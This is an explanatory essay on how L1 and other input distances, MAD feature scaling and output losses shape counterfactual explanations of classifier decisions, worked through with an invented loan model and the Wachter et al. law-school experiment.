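# L1 input distances and task-specific output distances in counterfactual explanations

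## What a counterfactual explanation minimises

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for a model to give another output. In the usual example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. This explanation doesn't describe how the lender's model works. That was much of its appeal to Wachter and colleagues, because a modern model can have millions of interacting variables, which a layperson could hardly follow, and firms have commercial reasons to keep their models private. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again.

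They define a counterfactual explanation roughly as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that if those variables had taken other values and all others had stayed the same, the model would have returned score p'. Many such statements can be true of a single decision. The ideal one changes the values as little as possible, and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the score is p'.

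Machine-learning work on counterfactual explanations builds on David Lewis's 1973 philosophical account of counterfactuals. On what Kment calls the received view in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, "if p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true when q holds in all the closest possible worlds where p holds. Philosophers have never agreed on how to weigh one respect of similarity against another when they compare worlds. Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that Lewis admitted this was the weak spot of his theory. An explanation method has to compute closeness, so whoever builds it has to supply a formula for distance.

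Choosing the closest input keeps changes that don't affect the prediction out of the explanation. Freiesleben imagines two alternative inputs that would both get the loan. The first is as close to the applicant as possible, and the second is identical except that it also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The model's prediction does not depend on gender, but a rejected applicant who saw only the second input would think gender was one of the causes. Any distance that grows with every changed feature rules out the second input, because the gender change puts it farther from the applicant than the first.

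To find the closest case, Wachter and colleagues turn model training around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x' that minimises

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here x is the original input, whose prediction needs explaining, and x' is the counterfactual, the altered input given as the explanation. The model's output for x' is f(x'). The target output y' is what the counterfactual should produce. It can be a value such as an average grade, a range such as anything above 1,000, or a class such as "approved". The squared term is the output distance, which many papers call the prediction loss, and d(x, x') is the input distance. The trade-off weight λ sets how much weight the output distance gets relative to the input distance. Wachter and colleagues raise λ in steps until the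 output is close enough to the target.

Some methods weight the input distance instead. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) presents one such method, DiCE, in which a larger weight keeps x' nearer to x and lets the output miss its target by more. DiCE also looks for several counterfactuals at once and favours sets whose members differ from one another. The reversed weight matters when comparing methods. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) ran DiCE alongside three methods that weight the squared error, and started DiCE's weight at 10 and lowered it by factors of ten until counterfactuals appeared.

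The input distance compares two applicants and can be calculated from their application forms without running the model. The output distance compares a prediction with a target, so two applicants have the same output distance if the model gives them the same score, however different they are. SLDS LMU's *Counterfactual Explanations*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, separates a distance on "feature space" from a distance on "prediction space" and describes the choice of both as crucial. The slides also use an L1 distance, |f(x') − y'|, for the output of a regression model. From here on, L1 without further qualification refers to the input distance.

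Another option is to drop the output distance and require the output to meet the target. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), by Russell, a co-author of the 2017 paper, minimises d(x, x') alone, among the inputs that get the desired response from the classifier. The two-part sum replaces that requirement with a penalty, which a solver can reduce gradually when no input it has tried yet meets the target.

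Minimising the sum does not by itself produce an explanation that a person would accept. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers minimise much the same sum to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Wachter and colleagues called such an input "a counterfactual by a different name", and complained that attack researchers mostly used distances that favour tiny changes to many variables. Freiesleben disputes that the two are the same, because a classifier that was always right would still have counterfactuals (a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9) but no adversarial examples. That seems correct by definition, but the practical complaint still holds, because minimising the sum with a poorly chosen d can return a thousand imperceptible edits when the reader needed one or two facts.

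### The input distance

An input distance reduces the list of feature changes, x' − x, to one number. Most methods use a distance from the Lp family, and researchers have explored L1 the most, according to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). If an explanation changes three features by (3, 0, −4), the L1 distance is 3 + 0 + 4 = 7.

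- L0 counts the features that changed: 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 0 + 4 = 7.
- L2 squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root: √(9 + 16) = 5.

Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count where it was.

Sparsity and proximity, two properties that people want from an explanation, correspond to different members of this family. Sparsity is how few features differ between x and x', and proximity is how small the changes are in total, whatever their number. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, treat both as requirements for a useful explanation, reasoning that people follow an explanation more easily when it involves few features and can more realistically carry out small changes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) measures sparsity with L0 and proximity with L1. Its "sparsity"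 score is a count of changed features, so a lower score means a sparser explanation.

Sparsity and proximity can disagree. An explanation that changes only the middle feature, by 8, is sparser than (3, 0, −4) because it changes one feature instead of two, but it is farther away in both L1 (8 against 7) and L2 (8 against 5). If the single change is 6 instead of 8, the sparser explanation is closer in L1 (6 against 7) but still farther away in L2 (6 against 5). Which explanation is more proximate therefore depends on the distance used.

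Papers differ on whether sparsity is separate from proximity. *NICE* (2021) treats sparsity as the kind of proximity that L0 measures, and gives the example of loan applicants who are willing to change their income but would rather not wait until they are older. *CARE* (2021) separates the two and warns that minimising feature distance does not necessarily minimise the number of changed features. These positions are compatible, since the distance in *CARE* adds up the sizes of the changes and L0 ignores size. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the same distinction to sort existing methods into those that minimise the set of changed features and those that allow broader changes as long as the total shift, measured in L1 for instance, stays small.

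Minimising L0, the number of changed features, would be the direct way to keep changes few, but it is computationally difficult. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi point out that this count is not differentiable, so gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most neural networks, cannot work on it directly. Mothilal and colleagues leave sparsity out of their objective because it is non-convex, and deal with it after the search. L1 is the common substitute because minimising it tends to leave many features unchanged.

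Wachter and colleagues chose a weighted version of L1:

d(x, x') = Σₖ |xₖ − x'ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it allows features in different units, such as pounds and years, to be added together. They called this distance "a sensible first choice" and said others should refine it to suit the subject and the task. Later work has often kept it. For example, Mothilal and colleagues also divide by the MAD for continuous features, but average the results instead of adding them as the 2017 formula does.

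### The output distance

Three output distances recur in the literature.

- Squared error, (f(x') − y')², is the square of the gap between the model's output and a numerical target.
- Cross-entropy, −log P(y' | x'), is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target class.
- Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z·logit), falls in a straight line as the score improves and stays at zero once the score passes a margin.

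The logit in the last of these is a classifier's raw score before it is converted into a probability, and z is 1 or −1 depending on which of two classes is the target. Mothilal and colleagues use this formula.

The 2017 paper used squared error for both its regression example and its classification example. In the first, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They then asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be 0, the average on the normalised scale. The second network took eight variables about women of Pima heritage, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returned a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1. The researchers asked what would give a particular woman a score of 0.5. One answer was a two-hour serum insulin level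 of 154.3, which gave her a score of 0.51.

The target was therefore a number in both cases. Even for the classifier, they asked for a point on the risk scale rather than the label "at risk" or "not at risk". Squared error is a natural way to measure the distance from a point, but it is less obviously suited to a target that is a class, where any score on the right side of the threshold would do. They argued for their input distance at some length but, with little comment, borrowed the squared error from model training.

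Later work tends to choose the output loss according to the task. In *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, Kinjo (2026) replaces the squared term with a general loss, giving the objective λℓ(f(x'), y') + d(x, x'), and reports that squared error is the common choice for continuous outcomes and cross-entropy for binary ones. This is a convention that Kinjo does not present as the result of a comparison, and it is not universal. When *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) describes earlier work, it gives squared error as its example of an output loss, alongside the L1 distance with MAD scaling. DiCE, *CARE* and *FlowCF* all use hinge loss for classifiers.

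### A loan to work with

An invented lender makes the pieces concrete. Its model is linear, with money in thousands of pounds:

logit = 0.08·income − 0.20·debt + 0.10·years in job − 3

The applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 8 and 2 years in the job. The logit is therefore 2.4 − 1.6 + 0.2 − 3 = −2. A logit s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.12 here. Approval requires a logit of 0, or a probability of 0.5, so the applicant's logit is 2 too low.

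Suppose approval is the target class, with y' = 1. For the original application, the input distance is 0 and only the output distance contributes to the objective. That distance is 0.78 as a squared error on the probability, 2.13 as a cross-entropy (with natural logarithms), or 3 as a hinge loss. Raising the income to £45,000, the figure in the 2017 illustration, while keeping the debt and the job the same, increases the logit to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31. The three losses fall to 0.48, 1.17 and 1.8, and the input distance rises to £15,000. However, this lender would still refuse the loan. The altered application lacks validity, the property of producing the target output, so it would be false to tell the applicant that £45,000 was enough.

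The remaining numbers measure how much each feature varies among the lender's applicants and how strongly the model responds to it. A feature's scaled sensitivity is the change in the output, here the logit, when that feature rises by one MAD. For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the MAD.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Coefficient | MAD | Scaled sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£000) | 30 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |
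| Debt (£000) | 8 | −0.20 | 3 | −0.6 |
| Years in job | 2 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.4 |

Per pound, the coefficient for debt is two and a half times the size of the one for income. But income has the larger effect per MAD, because one MAD more income (£10,000) raises the logit by 0.8, while one MAD less debt (£3,000) raises it by 0.6.

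## Why an L1 input distance changes few features

The loan applicant's logit is 2 below the approval threshold, and one MAD of extra income raises it more than a one-MAD change in any other feature does. An explanation that minimizes L1 input distance therefore raises income until the lender approves and leaves debt and years in the job unchanged. For the same model and applicant, an L2 distance changes all three.

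### The proof for a linear model

Measure every change in MADs, the unit that Wachter and colleagues chose. Let uₖ be the change in feature k, sₖ its scaled sensitivity, and G the gap that the logit has to make up, which is 2 here. In a linear model the logit rises by Σ sₖuₖ, so any set of changes that just closes the gap satisfies

G = Σ sₖuₖ ≤ Σ |sₖ||uₖ| ≤ max|s| × Σ |uₖ|

The first inequality holds because removing minus signs cannot make a sum smaller, and the second because no |sₖ| is larger than max|s|. The last factor, Σ |uₖ|, is the L1 distance, which must therefore be at least G / max|s|. For this applicant, that is 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 MADs.

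Raising the income alone by 2.5 MADs, or £25,000, gives exactly that minimum distance. The new income is £55,000 and the logit is 4.4 − 1.6 + 0.2 − 3 = 0. No other answer is as close, because changing debt or years in the job would make the second inequality strict, since their sensitivities are 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.8 for income.

This argument fixes the gap in advance, whereas minimizing the two-part objective also determines how much of the gap to close. Income is still the only feature that changes, because changing it alone reaches any higher logit with the smallest input distance. Switching from squared error to cross-entropy or hinge loss can change how much income rises, but it cannot make the debt change.

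Research on people who game classifiers arrives at the same rule. *The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) models applicants who alter their features to get past a linear classifier, with a separate cost per unit of change for each feature. An applicant can always minimize the total cost by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. If the unit cost is 1/MAD, that ratio is the scaled sensitivity. The paper uses this weighted L1 cost where each feature has its own action, and an L2 cost where one action can affect several features.

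### What L2 does with the same applicant

The L2 distance is smallest when each change is proportional to its feature's scaled sensitivity, so that uₖ = G·sₖ / Σs². For the loan, Σs² is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 1.16, so the changes are 1.38 MADs more income, 1.03 MADs less debt and 0.69 MADs more time in the job.

| | Income (£000) | Debt (£000) | Years in job | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
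| L1 answer | +25 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| L2 answer | +13.8 | −3.1 | +2.8 | 3.10 | 1.86 |

Both answers bring the logit to 0. The L2 answer is 24% farther from the original input than the L1 answer when measured in L1, and the L1 answer is 35% farther than the L2 answer when measured in L2. An applicant who could find £14,000 a year but not £25,000 might well prefer the L2 answer, if the other two changes were also possible.

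The difference comes from how much a small change adds to the distance. Under L1, every MAD adds the same amount, whether it is the first or the tenth. Under squared L2, which has the same minimum as L2, moving a feature by u MADs from its original value adds u², so the first small step adds almost nothing. Starting from the income-only answer, cutting the debt by a tenth of a MAD, or £300, raises the logit by 0.06, so the income can come down by 0.075 MADs. This swap raises the L1 distance from 2.5 to 2.525 but lowers the squared L2 distance from 6.25 to 5.89. A small enough swap lowers the squared L2 distance for any feature that affects the model's output, which is why L2 changes all of them.

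The same result appears in a plot of income rises against debt reductions, both in MADs, with the job held fixed. The applications within a given L1 distance of the original form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and those within a given L2 distance form a disc. The approval boundary is a straight line that crosses the income axis at 2.5 and the debt axis at 3.33. As the diamond grows, it first meets the line at its corner on the income axis, at 2.5, where the debt change is zero. The disc first meets the line when its radius is 2, at 1.6 MADs more income and 1.2 MADs less debt. With p features, the L1 ball has 2p corners, each corresponding to a change in only one feature.

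The slope of the L1 distance jumps at its corners. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* points out that when a solution is sparse, the minimum lies exactly where the gradient is discontinuous, which makes it harder for a plain gradient method to find. Some solvers handle this with soft-thresholding, which sets small changes to exactly zero. The proof describes the true minimum, and a solver that stops near it may still have changed every feature.

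*Optimal Robust Recourse with Lp-Bounded Model Change* (2025) compares two exact algorithms with variants of ROAR, a gradient-based method, on logistic regression models for two lending datasets. All of these methods look for changes that would still work if the lender's model shifted somewhat. The exact algorithms changed far fewer features. As the weight on the input distance became very small, the ROAR variants appeared to change every feature, while the exact algorithms changed the same number as before on one dataset and one or two more on the other.

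L2 spreads changes across many features only where small changes are possible. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) computes exact counterfactuals for trees whose splits test weighted sums of features. On images of handwritten digits, where a pixel can take any shade of grey, L1 changed a few pixels by a lot and L2 changed most pixels by a little. On census data, where eight of the twelve features are categories such as occupation or marital status, the paper's worked example used L2 and still changed only three features. Categories cannot change by small amounts, and if features are coded as 0 or 1, L1 and squared L2 both equal the number of changes, because each change and its square are 1.

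### When the closest answer is not the sparsest

The single-feature result also assumes that the best feature can change as far as necessary. Suppose this applicant's income can rise by at most £15,000. That adds 1.2 to the logit, so another 0.8 is needed. Debt gives the next largest increase in the logit per MAD, and paying off £4,000 adds the remaining 0.8. The closest counterfactual under L1 now changes two features, at a distance of 1.5 + 1.33 = 2.83 MADs.

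Changing one feature could also be enough, since twenty more years in the job would add 2 to the logit with no change in income or debt. That change has a distance of 5 MADs, so minimizing L1 rules it out, whereas minimizing L0 would select it. L1 measures total distance and adds no penalty for changing another feature, so minimizing it favors two small changes over one large one whenever the two add up to a smaller distance. This is probably better for the applicant, who would otherwise have to wait until 2046 for a loan, but it means that minimizing L1 does not guarantee the fewest changes.

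When linear conditions bound the acceptable region, at least one L1-closest answer changes no more features than the number of conditions it only just meets. In the original loan example, the answer only just met one condition, approval, and changed one feature. With income capped, the answer is also at the cap, so it may need to change two features. An L1 explanation can therefore become less sparse as a lender adds realistic limits on what may change.

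Whether an applicant would rather minimise the number of changes (L0) or their total size (L1) depends on what makes change difficult. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) defends L1 as a measure of total effort, assuming that features are independent and that the effort of changing each one grows linearly. It also accepts the case for L0, because people can often work on only a few things at once and may then prefer fewer changes even if the total is larger.

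Someone who wants a counterfactual with the fewest changed features can sometimes minimise that number (L0) directly instead of using L1. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes OCEAN, a method that formulates the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, OCEAN found exact optima within seconds under L0, L1 and L2, with L0 only slightly slower.

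In practice, explanations that change few features often also have a small L1 distance. *GeCo* (2021) presents a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidates, designed to favor explanations with few changes. For a decision tree trained on credit data, it changed 1.27 features on average, against 3.39 for MACE, its best competitor. GeCo's explanations were also the closest on average in L1. The comparison tests the solvers as much as the objectives, because a competitor's explanation that is farther away than GeCo's cannot be the L1 optimum.

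For features with finitely many possible values, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* proves that an explainer that returns the closest alternatives, under any distance measure, belongs to the same family as one that returns the alternatives with the fewest changed features. The paper calls this family "credulous sufficient reasons". An explanation in this family consists of new feature values that change the prediction when they replace the old ones in this particular input, but not necessarily in other inputs. The paper also proves that each explainer amounts to ranking all the candidates and returning the top-ranked ones.

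The two rankings can differ, as the paper shows with a classifier that picks an outing for a friend. On a hot day it picks the beach, and either mild or freezing weather would change its choice. The fewest-changes explainer returns both alternatives, since each changes one feature. If a distance places hot weather closer to mild than to freezing, an explainer that minimizes that distance returns only the mild day.

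Another explainer in the paper has a weaker requirement than making the fewest changes. It accepts an explanation if no smaller subset of the changed features could change the prediction, whatever values they took. With figures rounded to whole thousands and whole years, the capped applicant's two-feature answer meets this requirement. Changing income alone is not enough because of the cap, and changing debt alone is not enough because paying off all £8,000 adds only 1.6. So neither change can be dropped from the L1 answer, even though another answer changes fewer features.

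The paper proves that, for yes/no features and a classifier written as a logical formula, finding a closest explanation and finding one with the fewest changes are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case of either problem efficiently. None of its theorems is specific to L1, and none shows that a distance-based explainer will change few features. The evidence for that has to come from the geometry of L1 and from experiments.

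### Ties between features

The proof yields a single feature only if one scaled sensitivity is strictly the largest. Suppose that the MAD for years in the job were 8 instead of 4. Its scaled sensitivity would then be 0.8, the same as income's. The applicant could earn £25,000 more, stay in the job 20 more years, or do half of each, and all three changes would have an L1 distance of 2.5 MADs. An edge of the L1 ball would then lie on the approval boundary. All points on that edge are equally distant from the applicant's current position, so the number of features in the applicant's explanation would depend on details of the solver, such as where it starts.

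One of the tied answers always changes only a single feature. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover such an answer from any of the others by moving the whole distance into one of the tied features. Ahmadi and colleagues remove ties by changing the classifier instead. Their learning algorithm needs the direction in which people moved, so it adds a small amount to the classifier's weight on one of the tied features to make that feature the unique best choice.

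Near-ties may be a bigger problem than exact ties, which are rare in real data. The L1 answer is £25,000 more income if the MAD for years in the job is 7.9, but 20 more years in the job if the MAD is 8.1. A few new applicants in the lender's files could change the MAD by that much. The L1 advice would then switch completely even though the model had not changed, while the L2 answer would hardly change.

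### Models that are not linear

In a curved model, the scaled sensitivities vary with the input, and the relevant ones are those at the counterfactual. If x' is the L1-closest input that reaches the target, the model is smooth there, and no feature is at a limit, then all the changed features have equally large scaled sensitivities at x', and no unchanged feature has a larger one. If some feature had a larger scaled sensitivity than one of the changed features, changing the first slightly more and the second slightly less would reach the target at a smaller distance. Several features can meet this condition in a linear model only if their scaled sensitivities are already equal, but in a curved model the sensitivities can become equal as the features change.

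Suppose that each extra pound of income helps the applicant less than the one before, so that an income rise of u MADs adds 0.8u − 0.05u² to the logit. Income's sensitivity starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.6, the same as debt's, after a rise of 2 MADs. That rise adds 1.4 to the logit, and beyond it, reducing debt raises the logit more per MAD than increasing income does. The L1 answer is £20,000 more income and £3,000 less debt, a total distance of 3 MADs. Changing income alone would take about £31,000, or 3.10 MADs. The L1 answer therefore changes a second feature to shorten the distance by about 0.1 MADs, and many applicants would prefer the simpler answer.

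Sometimes changing a single feature cannot reach the target. Suppose two features both start at zero, and a model approves when both changes are positive and their product u₁·u₂ is at least 1. If either feature stays at zero, so does the product. The closest approved point under L1 is (1, 1), at a distance of 2, and L2 selects the same point. The sensitivities at the original input don't help find it, because both are zero there. *GeCo* tests its search on an extreme version of this problem, using artificial classifiers that approve only when every one of up to twelve features passes its own threshold, so an applicant who fails all twelve has to change all twelve under any distance.

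Wachter and colleagues chose L1 partly because it changes few features, and it did so even with their nonlinear networks. They also offered a statistical interpretation, in which L1 corresponds to independent errors drawn from a Laplace distribution. For the law-school network, they computed explanations for five students under both distances, restricting race to its two valid values. The squared L2 explanations changed every student's earlier grade-point average by 0.1 or 0.2. The L1 explanations left those averages unchanged; three changed only the entrance-exam score, and the other two changed the score and the student's race.

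The comparison covers only five students, and it isn't quite clean because Wachter and colleagues scaled the squared distance by standard deviations and the L1 distance by MADs. But rescaling alone could not have produced exact zeros under L2, because a small change in grade-point average always adds almost nothing to the squared distance. In their diabetes example, L1 changed only insulin level for two women, and both glucose and insulin for a third. A curved response would explain the second change, and so would a limit on one of the features, since the researchers kept every variable within the range of the training data.

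L1 loses most of its advantage over L2 with ordinary decision trees, where every split tests a single feature. Each final group of such a tree, called a leaf, covers a box of inputs with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. To move an input into the box, every feature outside its limits has to change to the nearest limit, and the rest can stay the same. A larger change in one feature can't replace a change needed in another, so the same point in the box is closest under both L1 and L2.

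Over the whole tree, unweighted L1 and L2 can give different solutions because the closest leaf can depend on the distance, although Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada state that the solutions are the same there too. For example, if one approving leaf requires changes of (3, 0) and another requires (2, 2), the first is closer under L1 (3 against 4), but the second is closer under squared L2 (8 against 9). So even for these trees, L1 can reduce the number of features changed, but only by leading to a different leaf.

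### What one explanation reveals about the model

The corners that make L1 changes sparse also limit how much each counterfactual reveals about the classifier. Otto and colleagues ask how many counterfactuals someone would need to copy a linear classifier exactly. They allow the copier to submit any input and assume the explainer always returns the closest point on the boundary, under a distance the copier knows. With L2, or any other norm that is differentiable away from zero, one counterfactual is enough to locate the boundary. With L1 and p features, their method uses p + 1.

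In the loan example, the L2 answer moves the three features by 1.38, −1.03 and 0.69 MADs, which are in the same ratio as the scaled sensitivities, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4. Anyone who sees the explanation can therefore work out the relative weight of every feature. The new application also lies exactly on the approval boundary, which fixes the threshold. To copy the model, someone then needs to know only which side of the boundary gets approved, and a refused applicant already knows that. Geometrically, this works because only one flat boundary can touch a smooth ball at a given point.

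Many different boundaries can touch the L1 ball at the same corner. The L1 counterfactual therefore shows that income has the largest scaled sensitivity and that an income of £55,000 would be enough, but it puts only an upper limit on the other features' sensitivities. The explanation would be the same if the weight on debt, per pound, were anything from zero to three and a third times the weight on income. To find out more, someone copying the model has to collect further points on the boundary. The first counterfactual shows the direction in which L1 always moves. The copier then submits p inputs chosen so that their counterfactuals are independent points on the boundary, which are enough to determine it. If the first input is already on the boundary, finding the direction takes more queries, and the total can reach 2p − 1.

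For the three-feature loan model this means four explanations instead of one, and for a model with twenty features it means twenty-one. This gives only a little protection, since one person could collect that many through a web form in an afternoon. The protection comes from the corners of the L1 ball, not from sparsity itself. Otto and colleagues obtain the same count for L∞, which measures only the largest single change. The L∞ ball also has corners, but they lie where every feature changes by the same amount. For the loan, the L∞ explanation would change each feature by 1.11 MADs: £11,100 more income, £3,300 less debt and 4.4 more years in the job.

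The L1 explanation does not mention debt, although this lender penalises debt more heavily per pound than it rewards income. The applicant, like someone trying to copy the model, therefore cannot learn from the explanation how debt affects the decision. Wachter and colleagues warn against treating a feature's absence from an explanation as evidence that it did not affect the decision, particularly for protected characteristics. Their law-school explanations changed the race of both black students but of none of the three white students, although the same network had scored all five.

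## How features are scaled before their changes are added up

An L1 distance adds a change in pounds to a change in years, so someone has to decide how many pounds count as much as one year. Otherwise, the weighting depends on the units used in the lender's database.

In the loan example, taking £1,000 off the debt raises the logit by 0.20, another year in the job raises it by 0.10, and another £1,000 of income raises it by 0.08. Without weights, these changes all add the same distance, so the closest approved application has the whole £8,000 debt paid off, which adds 1.6 to the logit, and four more years in the job, which add the remaining 0.4. If the lender stored debt in pounds instead of thousands, with the same model and applicant, paying off £1 would add as much distance as another year in the job but raise the logit by only 0.0002. The closest approved application would then have 20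 more years in the job and the same debt.

| How the lender stores the data | Unweighted L1 answer | MAD-weighted L1 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debt in £000, job in years | Clear the debt, 4 more years in the job | £25,000 more income |
| As above, but debt in pounds | 20 more years in the job | £25,000 more income |
| As above, but job in months and debt in £000 | Clear the debt, £5,000 more income | £25,000 more income |
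| Debt in pounds and job in months | £25,000 more income | £25,000 more income |

Dividing the change in a feature by that feature's MAD makes the result independent of the units used. Switching from thousands of pounds to pounds, for example, multiplies both the change in debt and the MAD of debt by 1,000, so their ratio stays the same.

### The median absolute deviation

For a feature k, with Xⱼₖ as person j's value, the formula is

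MADₖ = medianⱼ |Xⱼₖ − medianₗ(Xₗₖ)|

Suppose five applicants earn 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200 thousand pounds. The median income is 30, and the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170. The median of those distances is 10, so the MAD is £10,000. The standard deviation of the same incomes is £68,800, nearly all of it due to the top earner. If that person earned £50,000 instead, the standard deviation would drop to £10,800 and the MAD would still be £10,000.

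Wachter and colleagues gave this robustness to outliers as a reason for using the MAD instead of the more usual standard deviation. If a lender divides by standard deviations, one very high income in its files can change the advice it gives other applicants. Suppose the standard deviations are £4,400 for debt and 5.9 years for time in the job. If the highest income is £50,000, one standard deviation of income adds 0.86 to the logit and one of debt adds 0.88, so the L1 answer is to clear the debt and then raise income by £5,000. If the highest income is £200,000 instead, one standard deviation of income adds 5.5, and the answer is to raise income by £25,000.

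MAD weights correct only for multiplying a feature by a constant, which is why *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* calls them scale-free "in some limited sense". If the lender recorded the logarithm of income, the rise from £30,000 to £55,000 would be 2.1 MADs in this group of five instead of 2.5.

### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues compared three distances on their law-school network: unscaled squared L2, squared L2 scaled by the standard deviation, and L1 with MAD weights. The network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and, by their count, 941 weights. The target for all five students was a predicted score of 0, the average.

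The next table gives the results when the search could set race to any number. Each cell lists grade average, exam score and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black.

| Predicted score | Original input | L2, unscaled | L2, scaled | L1, MAD weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 |
| 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 |
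| −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 |
| −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 2.7, 37.4, 0.2 | 2.4, 39.3, 0.2 |
| −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 |

Race is coded as either 0 or 1, so no student can have a value of −1.0 or 0.1. The researchers therefore ran each search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer answer. All the answers they kept had race at 0, so the second table lists only grade average and exam score.

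| Original input | L2, unscaled | L2, scaled | L1, MAD weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Without scaling, the counterfactual for one student requires a negative grade average, and another student's requires 8.4. A one-point change is large for a grade average and small for an exam score, but the unscaled distance counts both equally. Scaling alone brings the grade averages into a believable range. Switching to L1 as well removes the small changes in grade average that remain, whether or not race is held fixed.

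The formula printed for the scaled L2 distance divides each squared change by the standard deviation. The units would cancel only if it divided by the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With this formula, storing debt in pounds instead of thousands of pounds would multiply the debt term by 1,000.

This may be only a misprint. In a squared distance, dividing one feature's term by a number makes that feature's change larger by the same factor relative to the others, if the model responds in much the same way throughout. In the unscaled answers with race fixed, the grade average moves two to three times as far as the exam score. In the scaled ones, the exam score moves 36 to 79 times as far as the grade average. Scaling therefore increased the exam score's relative change by a factor of roughly 100 to 200. If the divisors were standard deviations, the one for exam scores would have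 to be that many times the one for grade averages. Among these five students, exam scores span about 30 points and grade averages 1.3, a ratio of 23. So the experiment probably used variances, though five students are a small sample.

### Features with a MAD of zero

When more than half the people in a dataset share a value, that value is the median. The MAD is then zero, because more than half of the distances from the median are zero, and the 2017 formula divides by zero. This happens with every yes/no feature unless the split is exactly 50/50, in which case the median is ambiguous. It can also happen with amounts, such as debt if 60% of applicants had none.

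Race in the law-school data is such a feature, because only 6% of the students identified as black. Wachter and colleagues don't report a separate weight for race, but they must have used a finite one. Their L1 search changed race, in one case from 1 to 0.1.

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* addresses the problem by replacing the MAD of a binary feature with a multiple of its standard deviation. If a share q of people have a label, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is zero only when everyone or no one has the label. The multiple is meant to make the result comparable with the MADs of the other features. For a normal distribution, the MAD is Φ⁻¹(3/4) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹(3/4) is the point below which three quarters of a standard normal distribution lies.

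The paper gives Φ⁻¹(3/4) as about 1.48, but the value is 0.674, and 1.48 is its reciprocal. If the code multiplies the standard deviation by 1.48, the substitute MAD is 2.2 times too large, and label changes are underweighted by the same factor relative to numeric changes. If it multiplies the inverse of the standard deviation by 1.48, the weights are correct. The paper's wording fits either reading, since it also uses the phrase "scaled inverse standard deviation".

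This error could change an explanation. Suppose 10% of loan applicants have a guarantor, and that finding one would raise this applicant's logit by the full 2 points. The standard deviation is 0.3, so adding a guarantor is a change of 4.9 MADs with the correct constant and 2.2 with the wrong one. Raising income by £25,000 is a change of 2.5 MADs. The lender would tell the applicant to make the smaller change, which is to earn more with the correct constant and to find a guarantor with the wrong one.

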